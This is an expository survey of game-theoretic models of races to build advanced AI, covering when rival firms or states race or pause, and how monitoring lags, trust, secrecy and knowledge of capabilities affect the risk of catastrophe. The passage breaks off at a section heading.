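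Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that expecting a rival to race does not make racing the best reply once a race is under way. In his model, two players can deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them, the leader, does so. If the leader's system is safe, the leader gets all or nearly all of the prize. If it is unsafe, both players suffer the same disaster.

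Suppose the prize is worth 100, the disaster costs each player 200, deployment costs 10, and a system deployed now has a 60% chance of being safe. The leader, who deploys, can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 − 10, or −30. The follower can expect −0.4 × 200, or −80. A player therefore expects to lose by deploying, but to lose 50 more by letting the other side deploy. If the disaster costs 400, the expectations fall to −110 and −160, which are still 50 apart. The size of the disaster doesn't change the difference because the follower suffers it too.

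Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With the original numbers, it runs from about 17 to 150. Below 17 the prize doesn't cover the cost of deployment, and above 150 deployment is worthwhile despite the danger. A worse disaster widens the region because it raises the upper limit without changing the lower one.

Someone facing a risky and irreversible investment normally gains by waiting, because they can learn more before committing. Tan's players would also gain, since more research makes their systems safer. But a player that waits while its rival deploys still faces the same disaster and loses the prize. Tan therefore expects that even a "warning shot", a serious AI accident that everyone survives, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making the winner share the prize.

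A developer that thinks its own system is safer has another reason to deploy first. If it thinks its system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance, the advantage of deploying first grows from 50 to 70. Doubling the harm from the disaster now raises that advantage to 90. The developers most worried about catastrophe may therefore hurry the most, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals.

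All of this follows from comparing the leader's payoff with the follower's, which is the right comparison for a player certain that its rival will deploy if it doesn't. Tan acknowledges that Abraham and colleagues study countries deciding whether to start a race, while he takes the opponent's acceleration as the default.

Now suppose the rival might also wait. A lasting mutual wait is worth 0, and a player thinks its rival will wait with probability p. Waiting then brings an average loss of 80(1 − p), and deploying brings a loss of 30, so waiting is better if p is above 62.5%. Doubling the loss from the disaster to 400 halves this threshold to about 31%, much as in the model of Abraham and colleagues. A shared disaster can therefore deter a player only if the player thinks restraint might prevent it.

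Tan's pessimism is still partly justified, because a rival that waits today may deploy tomorrow. If both players expect somebody to deploy next year, each would like to deploy a day before the other. The same reasoning applies to that earlier date, so the expected date can keep moving earlier until it reaches the present. The players can avoid this only if they have some reason to think mutual waiting will last.

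### When self-interest favors a pause

In the models of Tan and of Abraham and colleagues, a player cannot reduce the danger by being careful while its rival races. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the risk instead depends on how carefully the winner has worked, and a careful state can still win. If a disaster would be bad enough, pausing can therefore be the best reply even to a rival that races.

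The model has two states and four main variables. The capability gap is how far the front-runner leads the laggard. The winner's advantage, which other models call enmity, is how much less a state values a rival's safe success than its own. It runs from 0, where the two outcomes are equally good, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The cost of uncontrolled AI is measured against the value of a safe victory, so a cost of 2 means disaster is twice as bad as winning is good. Technological uncertainty determines how much a lead or a burst of speed improves a state's chance of winning.

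Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% chance of disaster if a state that raced wins, and none if a state that paused wins. They base the 15% on surveys, including one in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. These answers are opinions about a technology nobody has built, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

The model's formulas give the following results when the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1). In the right-hand column, the front-runner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

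| Cost of disaster | States are equal | One state is well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Depends on expectations | Front-runner pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Depends on expectations | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

When two states are equal, racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Both race if the cost is below about 1.6, and both pause if it is above about 8.9. In between, each does best by matching its rival, an assurance game that Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. At a cost of 2, racing is risk-dominant, because a state does better to pause only if it is at least 79% confident that its rival will pause too. At a cost of 5, 20% confidence is enough, so pausing is risk-dominant.

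A smaller prize makes restraint easier here too. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the two limits drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint then improves a state's chances less.

When the gap is large, the front-runner will probably win without hurrying, so it has little reason to take risks. The laggard will probably lose unless it cuts corners, and at a cost of 2 it does so even though the front-runner has paused. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. A front-runner that pauses because it feels secure may therefore give the laggard its only chance to win.

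Some features of the model favor restraint. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, at no risk. This is closer to slow, careful development than to a moratorium, which would keep both states from getting superintelligence for as long as it lasted. The game also has only two players and one round, and both players consider disaster equally bad. Roussel and colleagues suggest that adding more states would probably make a pause harder to justify.

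They also argue that the perceived harm of a catastrophe has been rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. These are good evidence of concern, but they don't show that any government thinks a catastrophe would be more than 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good, since a government with a safety institute may still put winning first. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

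### When the rival's choice depends on one's own

All these calculations treat the rival's behavior as something to predict. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that a government can also influence it. They concede that racing may be warranted against a rival certain to race whatever happens, though they take no firm position on this. But they think no real rival is certain to race, and that a country that starts racing makes its rivals more likely to race too.

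Their payoffs change in the opposite direction from those in the game at the start, where a growing prize turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3, mutual racing 2, racing alone 4 and holding back alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and racing alone to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate. They then raise mutual restraint to 5 for the benefits of cooperation, which turns the game into an assurance game. With these final payoffs, a country should hold back if it is more than one-third confident that its rival will. Racing would be the best reply to a rival that is, say, 80% likely to race, so a country need not be certain that its rival will race. They caution that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact size.

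Even in a prisoner's dilemma, pausing can be the better choice if it makes the rival more likely to pause. In the first game with w = 4, racing is better whatever the rival does. But suppose B will see A's choice before making its own, and is 70% likely to pause if A pauses but only 20% likely if A races. A's expected payoff is then 2.1 from pausing and 1.6 from racing. In this game, pausing is better if it raises the chance of B pausing by more than 33⅓ percentage points.

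Nobody has measured how strongly AI powers influence one another in this way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in July 2025 that a true race to AGI had not begun. They noted that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many of the best models were free to download. If they were right, AI powers could still influence at that time whether their rivals raced, but the argument doesn't show how those rivals would have responded to a pause.

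In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the cost of disaster can affect how a state that is well behind responds to the front-runner. When the cost is 2, the laggard races whatever the front-runner does. When the cost is 5, it races if the front-runner races and pauses if the front-runner pauses.

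## Can rival developers slow down together without an enforcer?

A developer that chooses its speed only once has to guess what its rival will do. In practice, developers can change speed at any time, and each can watch the other and respond. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether this is enough to make two profit-seeking firms hold back without a government or treaty forcing them to. They find that it can be, if the danger is large enough compared with the profits from racing and neither firm can get far ahead in secret.

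### A race against a moving threshold

Each firm picks a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any moment. Its capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g that neither firm can affect. A firm races at speed 1, pauses at speed 0, and paces when it stays level with the threshold at speed g.

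Disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster arrives, depends only on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold, so slowing down doesn't make a firm safer if its rival races past it.

Until a disaster occurs, a firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. With α = 2 and β = 1, a gain of 0.1 in capability raises a firm's own profit by 22% and cuts its rival's by about 10%. If both firms gain 0.1, both profits rise by about 11%.

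Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed (g = 1/2), the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, and the hazard is constant whenever the leader is above the threshold. The firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 and are worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 times the starting rate of profit. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of 1, but the hazard acts like extra discounting, so they are worth 1/(2 + hazard) times the starting rate.

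### Three levels of danger

Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − g. If both firms speed up by that much, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 here. If only one firm speeds up, its profit grows faster by (1 − g)α, which is 1. Fudenberg and Koh show that these two gains separate three cases. When the hazard is below 0.5, only racing is an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

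The table gives a firm's payoff at one hazard in each range. The last two columns show what would happen if the rival never changed its speed.

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Racing while the rival paces | Pacing while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 | 0.303 |
| 0.75 | 0.400 | 0.364 | 0.444 | 0.267 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.238 |

At 0.3, the firms prefer a mutual race to mutual pacing. Each can also secure at least 0.435 by racing, whatever the other does, so no promise or threat could keep them pacing forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that an uninterrupted race is the only possible outcome in this lowest range if the discount rate and the hazard add up to more than a threshold, which is 5 with these values of α and β. Here the sum is only 3.3, so their proof doesn't exclude equilibria with temporary slowdowns, though an uninterrupted race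 is still an equilibrium.

At 0.75, two firms that had to fix their speeds permanently would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would race, and each would get 0.364 instead of 0.4. But these firms can respond to each other, which turns the dilemma into an assurance game. If a firm expects its rival to start racing as soon as it does, breaking away brings 0.364 rather than 0.444, so it does better to keep pacing.

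At a hazard of 1.2, a firm doesn't benefit from breaking away even if its rival never responds. If the rival is certain to race, though, racing is still better than pacing, because the rival creates the danger either way. Fudenberg and Koh rule out the racing equilibrium by requiring each firm's plan to make sense from every possible position. A plan to race from every position fails this test, because a firm that was ahead and level with the threshold could remove the danger by itself until its rival caught up, and at this hazard it would do so even if the rival never slowed down. Two firms that start level could still race if each was sure that the other would, so the "only pacing" result does not rule out a race between them.

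Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth. If g rises to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and two firms facing a hazard of 0.3 can pace. If g falls to 0.2, the cutoffs rise to 0.8 and 1.6, and at a hazard of 0.75 they can only race.

Fiercer competition can also give firms more reason to hold back together. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, each firm loses more from its rival's progress, so a mutual race is less profitable. The lower cutoff drops to 0.25 while the upper one stays at 1, and firms can still get stuck in a race.

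### Why expectations decide the middle case

In the middle range, a firm cannot bring about pacing just by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader is level with the threshold and the follower is 0.1 behind. The hazard rises with distance above the threshold, but racing is worth as much as it would be with a constant hazard of 0.9. If the leader races at once, its payoff is 0.3448. If it paces until the follower catches up, and the follower then keeps racing, the leader has to race too and its payoff is only 0.3396, because the short period of safety doesn't make up for losing its lead.

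If the follower also starts to pace once it has caught up, the leader gets 0.370. On these numbers, the leader should slow down if it is more than about 17% confident that the follower will do this. With a constant hazard of 0.75, the threshold would be about 69%, because a race is less dangerous and the lead is worth more by comparison.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a larger lead makes slowing down less attractive, because the leader earns more for as long as it stays ahead and pacing lets the follower catch up. At a hazard of 0.75, a leader that is more than about 0.13 ahead does better to race forever, even if it is certain that the follower would pace after catching up. The opposite happens in the model of Roussel and colleagues, where a front-runner can pause because it will probably win anyway.

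Firms that race because of a mistaken expectation can also keep racing after they correct it. Suppose the two firms start level, each wrongly expects the other to race, and the hazard is again 0.75. After only 0.085 time units of racing, they are so far above the threshold that both would rather continue than stop, even if they came to trust each other completely. Stopping would mean giving up growth while the danger continued until safety caught up.

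The calls in 2026 to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up imply that the leading systems are already ahead of it. In the model, a pause that starts from that position is worthwhile only if the gap is small. However, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard rises no faster than in proportion to the distance above the threshold. If it rose much more steeply, a pause might be worthwhile even when the gap is large.

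### The threat of a future race

The simplest way to sustain pacing is a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger, in which both firms pace until either one stops, then race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that it works in the middle range whenever pacing is worth at least as much as a mutual race. At a hazard of 0.75, a firm that stops pacing and is caught immediately gets 0.364 instead of 0.4.

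The firms would carry out the punishment of racing forever without a court or regulator, because a firm that expects its rival to race forever does best by racing too. At a hazard of 1.2, the threat to race forever would no longer be credible, but the firms don't need it because neither would gain by breaking away from the slowdown.

The threat to race is weaker if the firms can forgive each other. Suppose firm A speeds up and firm B notices immediately. Each could still get close to 0.4 if both went back to pacing, but only 0.364 if B carried out its threat. If A expects B to see this and return to pacing, A has less reason to keep pacing in the first place. Fudenberg and Koh check that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone, but they do not require that the firms would still follow the plan if they could agree to start again.

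Firms can also cooperate in ways that benefit them both but leave everyone else in danger. If the discount rate and the hazard add up to less than α, two firms in the middle range can each earn more by taking turns to race while the other waits than they would by pacing. Their progress takes them above the threshold, so they accept a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid. The firms in the numerical example are too impatient for this arrangement.

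### What hidden models do to the threat

The grim trigger works well when each firm sees immediately what the other is doing. But AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. Before deployment, a model is invisible to the rival and creates neither profit nor risk.

A firm that starts racing in secret now has L units of time before its rival finds out. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival can never close because both firms have the same top speed. At a hazard of 0.75, the payoff from cheating is

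B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.25L))/2.25 + e^(−2.25L)/2.75

The first term is the cheater's profit while the rival is still pacing, and the second is its profit after the rival responds. Pacing is worth 0.4. Cheating is worth 0.364 with no lag, 0.380 with a lag of 0.1, and 0.418 with a lag of 0.5. Cheating and pacing are worth the same when e^(−2.25L) is 0.55, so cheating is worth more than pacing only if the lag L exceeds about 0.27 time units.

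The same formula with other hazards shows that firms can tolerate more secrecy when the danger is greater.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing cannot last |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

A time unit has no fixed length. If it lasted ten years, the firms would discount profits at 30% a year, the hazard of 0.75 would be 7.5% a year, and pacing could hold with a lag of up to 2.7 years. But a firm's own racing would then raise its profit by only about 22% a year. If AI profits respond to racing much faster than that, the unit is shorter than ten years and the longest workable lag is shorter than 2.7 years.

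This version may overstate the rewards of secrecy in two ways. Real followers can copy a leader's methods, so a lead gained in secret may not last. Models can also be dangerous before release, and Fudenberg and Koh cite a METR assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. A secret sprint would be less tempting if it brought danger before any profit.

With a lag, two firms that start level can get stuck in a race no matter how high the hazard is. A shorter lag makes pacing possible in more cases but doesn't guarantee that the firms will choose it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator working inside the company. Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), examines what happens when stopping is irreversible and a firm doubts that its rival is rational.

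### More firms, and disagreement about the risk

The industry has more than two leading firms, and a single one that races can put all of them in danger. Suppose a leader will pace only if it is at least 69% confident that everyone else will, and it thinks each rival is 90% likely to. It would pace if it had one rival, but with four rivals that decide independently, the chance that all of them pace is only 66%, which is too low.

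In two other models, restraint is also harder with more firms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though each expects to lose on average from achieving AGI. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each laboratory bears only part of the danger its own speed creates. Adding laboratories makes each one race harder if the danger to the whole industry at a given level of research stays the same.

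Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model and Gan's differ on how much one careful firm can achieve. In the first, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, competitors should slow down if one company convincingly commits to doing so, which can leave everyone better off. In Gan's, rivals slow only part of the way, so one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them. But each of Gan's laboratories chooses a fixed share of computing power for research, so it cannot promise to hold back for as long as the others do, or threaten to race if one cheats. Fudenberg and Koh's firms sustain pacing through such promises and threats. Gan's result is therefore better evidence about unconditional pledges to slow down than about conditional ones.

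Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know the hazard. But one company might put it at 0.3 and another at 0.9. The first would expect to earn more from a mutual race than from pacing, so no threat of a race would deter it. The second would prefer to pace, but its rival would race. Under a grim trigger, the firm less worried about disaster can therefore decide the outcome for both. A firm that privately agrees about the danger may also pretend to be less worried, hoping its rival will accept a smaller market share to avoid a race.

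The firms in the model care about disaster only because it would end their profits, but real firms may have other motives. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also considered the harm to everyone else. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China, although a government would weigh security as well as income.

Distrust between rival leaders could also affect pacing. Mint's opinion article *Data-centre slowdown* suggests that the leaders of the top laboratories may not trust one another with the power that advanced AI brings, and that each may believe only he can handle it well. If that distrust only makes a rival's gradual progress more painful, it works like a higher β and can favor mutual restraint. But if each leader fears that a rival will win outright, distrust could make pacing harder.

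### A prize that ends the game

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lead raises a firm's profits but never wins the race for good. A firm can keep racing however far behind it falls, which is why its threat of a future race can deter its rival. But a firm with a decisive strategic advantage could disable or take control of its rival, and would then face no punishment.

Even a small chance that a secret sprint brings permanent dominance could be enough to undo pacing. At a hazard of 0.75 and a lag of 0.1, cheating is worth 0.380 and pacing 0.4. If permanent dominance is worth 2 in total, five times as much as pacing, a chance of about 1.2% makes cheating the better choice. At a hazard of 1.2, where pacing would otherwise need no threat to sustain it, a chance of about 4.4% is enough. The prize of permanent dominance is an invented addition to the model.

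Tan reached a much bleaker result than Fudenberg and Koh about the same kind of shared disaster, largely because Tan's game ends when one player deploys AGI, so the loser cannot punish the winner afterward. Tan expects that verifying each side's research would slow the race during development but leave it unstable near the end, when one side could rush to deploy first. A rival that finds out a month later may be too late to respond.

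Gan tries to estimate how much of the pressure to race comes from the contest for commercial leadership. In the main scenario, three competing laboratories go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4%. The gap in risk has two causes, the contest and the laboratories' neglect of harm to their rivals. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. In a milder scenario, with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the average is 44%.

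However, Gan assumed that the laboratories would devote half their computing power to research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that choice. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not measurements. The estimate therefore shows how much the contest would have to matter for self-interested laboratories to race this hard.

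In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and the laboratories would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and foreign competitors can read what they release. Mint's article argues that the leader might gain only a month or two before others caught up, and that lasting dominance is implausible unless the winner disables its competitors. If the leading firms believed this, their situation would be closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, and a promise to race only if the other side did would carry more weight.

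## Does seeing more of a rival make the race safer?

Knowing how capable a rival is affects a race differently from knowing what the rival is doing. A developer that learns a rival is close behind may cut corners to stay ahead, but if it learns the rival has stopped, it may be able to stop too. A laboratory that publishes its research shows competitors how capable it is, but not whether it is holding back. A satellite photograph of a data center has the same limitation, since the chips inside could be training a more powerful model or answering customers' questions.

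### Knowing how capable everyone is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how knowledge of capability affects a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. In its model, each team's capability lies between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the disaster affects every team.

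A team gets a score of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity. A rival's success is therefore as bad for the team as a disaster when e is 1, and half as good as the team's own success when e is 0.5.

Suppose two teams compete, μ is 1.5, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. This is plausible because a laboratory may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. Since nothing distinguishes the teams, both choose the same safety level, s, and each has an even chance of winning.

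If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the team gains des/μ. But half the time it would have won anyway, and its AI is now less safe by d, which costs it d/2 on average. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

es/μ = 1/2, so s = μ/(2e)

At an enmity of 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25%. At an enmity of 0.5, the formula gives a safety level above 1, so both teams take every precaution and the risk is zero.

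If each team learns its own capability, x, but not its rival's, a weak team skimps on safety because it rarely wins and so has little to lose. Armstrong and colleagues find that each team chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e). At an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2, and the strongest possible team chooses 0.75, the same level that every team chose when it didn't know its own capability. The strongest team can't be more careful without too great a risk of losing, because weaker teams make up half of their disadvantage by skimping on safety. The winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk is 50%.

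If both teams know both capabilities, the winner's safety depends on the gap between them, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile if

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, however capable both teams are, and two equal teams take no precautions. The lead averages 0.5, but a lead above 1 can't raise safety any further, so the winner's safety averages 48% and the risk is 52%.

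| What each team knows | Risk at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 25% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 52% | 30% |

Knowledge raises the risk here because some teams learn that they have a special reason to hurry. A team that knows only its own capability may learn that it is weak, and teams that know both capabilities may learn that they are nearly level.

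The last two rows change order because lower enmity helps more when teams can see each other's capability. Halving enmity then doubles the leader's safety at any given gap, up to the maximum, because a trailing team that minds losing less is easier to discourage from overtaking. As a result, 44% of races become completely safe. A team that knows only its own capability can't tell whether its rival has been discouraged, so its safety rises by only a third, from x/2 to x/1.5. With μ at 1.5, the order changes at an enmity of about 0.85.

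The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the risks at the three levels of information are 70%, 75% and 75%. Extra teams can also make a race slightly safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. If μ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

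Keeping AI companies ignorant of their own and their rivals' capabilities isn't realistic, because they test their own models and appear together on public leaderboards. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. But their result is a good reason not to assume that publishing more about capabilities will make a close race safer. The leading laboratories' public scores were close in the spring of 2026.

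### When the better team can lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the score alone decides the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds luck. A team ahead by g on the same kind of score wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−mg)), where e is now the mathematical constant and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A team with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5, and 98% if m is 20.

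Teams gain little from cutting corners when luck mostly decides the winner, so less decisive races are usually safer. A race in which teams know neither capability is still at least as safe as one in which each knows only its own. But when races are less decisive, revealing both capabilities can reduce the risk even if enmity is high. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public capabilities make the race safer than private ones if m is below about 6, and more dangerous if m is somewhat above that. Rivals that know they are level have the most reason to cut corners when a tiny lead guarantees victory, so their corner-cutting falls fastest as a small lead becomes less decisive.

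Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as the technology gets closer. Around 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing major results on fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast the remaining work fairly accurately and was spending heavily and keeping its results secret. In the 2023 manuscript of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that sharing information about capabilities is safer early in a race and privacy is safer near the end. They also warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the danger.

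Countries have raced both when a rival's capability was hidden and when it was public. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. The launch of Sputnik publicly proved a rival's capability and led President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite program he had not treated as urgent. But South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without provoking its rivals into a race.

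These cases illustrate the theory but are weak evidence for it. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked one example for each combination of information and gap, and most of the examples show how fast a country built something, not how many precautions it skipped. The states in the model know how likely each capability is, but the missile case involves a false belief. So does Albert Einstein's regret about the atomic bomb, which the manuscript also mentions. He said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

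*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in a laboratory game made less safe choices when they fell behind. This fits the prediction that weak teams cut corners on safety, though the players risked much less than a company or government would.

### Seeing a rival stop

In these models, each team chooses its precautions without seeing what the other has chosen, so neither can respond. *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), the companion to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, lets rivals observe each other's conduct. In it, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Only developing more advanced AI creates danger, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

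In one version, which Fudenberg and Koh call a score contest, a firm at technology level x competes for a share of a prize that grows at rate β with the firm's own technology. The parameter γ determines how strongly the firms' shares depend on who is ahead. Here β is 0.3, γ is 1, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4.

A firm gains by continuing as long as its profit grows faster than the hazard. If it is level with its rival, its profit grows at β + γ/2, or 0.8. The hazard reaches 0.8 when

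0.2e^(0.4t) = 0.8, so t = ln(4)/0.4 ≈ 3.5

This is the highest level the frontier, meaning the more advanced firm's level, can reach. A firm whose rival never advanced already has most of the market, so it has less to gain by continuing. Its profit grows at only 0.3 + 1/(e^t + 1), which falls below the hazard at about 1.9. Fudenberg and Koh call this the monopolist's stopping point. If each firm instantly sees the other stop, the frontier must end between 1.9 and 3.5.

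Neither firm goes past the ceiling because each knows its rival would respond. If firm A stops at 3.5, firm B sees this and no longer has enough to gain from pulling ahead, so it stops too. If A stopped earlier, B could continue for a while and take some of A's customers. Each therefore wants the other to stop first, and in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for this level of rivalry, both continue to 3.5.

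The ceiling depends heavily on rivalry. If γ is 0, so that the firms always split the market evenly, both limits are about 1.0. If γ is 2, the ceiling rises to 4.7.

So perfect observation limits this race but doesn't make it safe. The cumulative chance of disaster is already 44% by the monopolist's stopping point and 78% by the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that if firms could restart, threats to race again might lead them to stop earlier, but might also sustain a race beyond the ceiling.

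### When news travels slowly

Firms rarely observe each other's actions instantly. Fudenberg and Koh next consider a firm that learns its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Until the news arrives, the firm can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

The paper isolates the effect of the lag with a simpler example, which has a constant hazard of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1. A firm's profit grows at 0.5 with its own technology and shrinks at 0.25 with its rival's. The danger is so great that both firms would gain if both stopped immediately. That outcome is worth 10 times a firm's current profit, compared with 1.18 times for a race that never ends and 0.74 times for stopping alone against a rival that never stops.

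If a firm stops first and its rival will stop on hearing the news, the stop is worth

0.74 + 9.26/(1 + 1.35L)

where L is the average monitoring lag. This beats the endless race as long as L is below 15. Disaster arrives after an average of one time unit of racing, so a firm should be willing to stop even if the news will probably come too late. A small chance of reaching the safe outcome is worth it because that outcome is so much better than the race. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is a lag of 7.

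When the lag is above the limit, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, although the firms can still stop if each expects the other to. When the lag is short enough, every equilibrium ends in a stop, and the firms' average overshoot of the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

### When a rival may never stop

All of this assumes that each firm is certain its rival will stop when stopping is in its interest. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that outcome. Such statements are encouraging, but a leader who intended to race anyway could say the same.

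Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a type of firm that never stops, which they call crazy. Trust is the probability that a rival is not of this type. Two willing firms might stop together on an agreed date, without waiting for proof. Alternatively, one might stop first and hope that the other follows when it hears. The trust each method requires depends on the monitoring lag. These are the results for the example with a hazard of 1:

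| Average monitoring lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 | 12% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 7.9% |
| 0 | 100% | 4.7% |

At a lag of 2, if trust is below 8.7%, every equilibrium is a race until disaster. Between 8.7% and 17%, willing firms can stop at once if they expect each other to, but they can also race forever. Above 17%, a firm would rather stop first than race indefinitely, which makes an endless race between two willing firms less likely. Fudenberg and Koh show that the probability of such a race is at most the square of the ratio between the odds of a willing rival needed for a firm to stop first and the actual odds. At 50% trust, this upper bound is about 4%.

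Faster detection always reduces the trust needed to stop first, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But it raises the trust needed to stop together, because each firm is more tempted to keep racing past the agreed date until it has proof that its rival stopped. If the rival is willing to stop, a firm that waits for proof loses 5.9 at a detection lag of 4 but only 1.9 at a lag of 0.5. If the rival will never stop, waiting avoids the 0.44 loss from stopping alone. When detection is fast, both firms prefer to wait for proof, so neither stops.

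Two firms with 8.3% trust can stop together when the detection lag is 4. If better monitoring cuts the lag to 2, they have too little trust either to stop together or to stop first, so they race until disaster. If it cuts the lag to 0.5, stopping first becomes worthwhile. The recovery may only be partial, since even with instant detection the bound allows two willing firms at this level of trust to race forever up to 30% of the time.

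The exact percentages mean little outside the example. Firms will stop at such low trust because the race is almost certain to destroy them. With a hazard of 0.6, the same formulas produce a similar reversal at 40% trust, but only for lags between about 2.2 and 2.7. Having enough trust to stop also doesn't make the world safe, because a single firm that never stops will eventually cause the disaster. At 8.3% trust, both firms are willing to stop in only 0.7% of cases.

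A monitoring system should come with an agreed date or order for stopping. Without either, a faster signal might leave everyone waiting for someone else to move.

### Why the models disagree about openness

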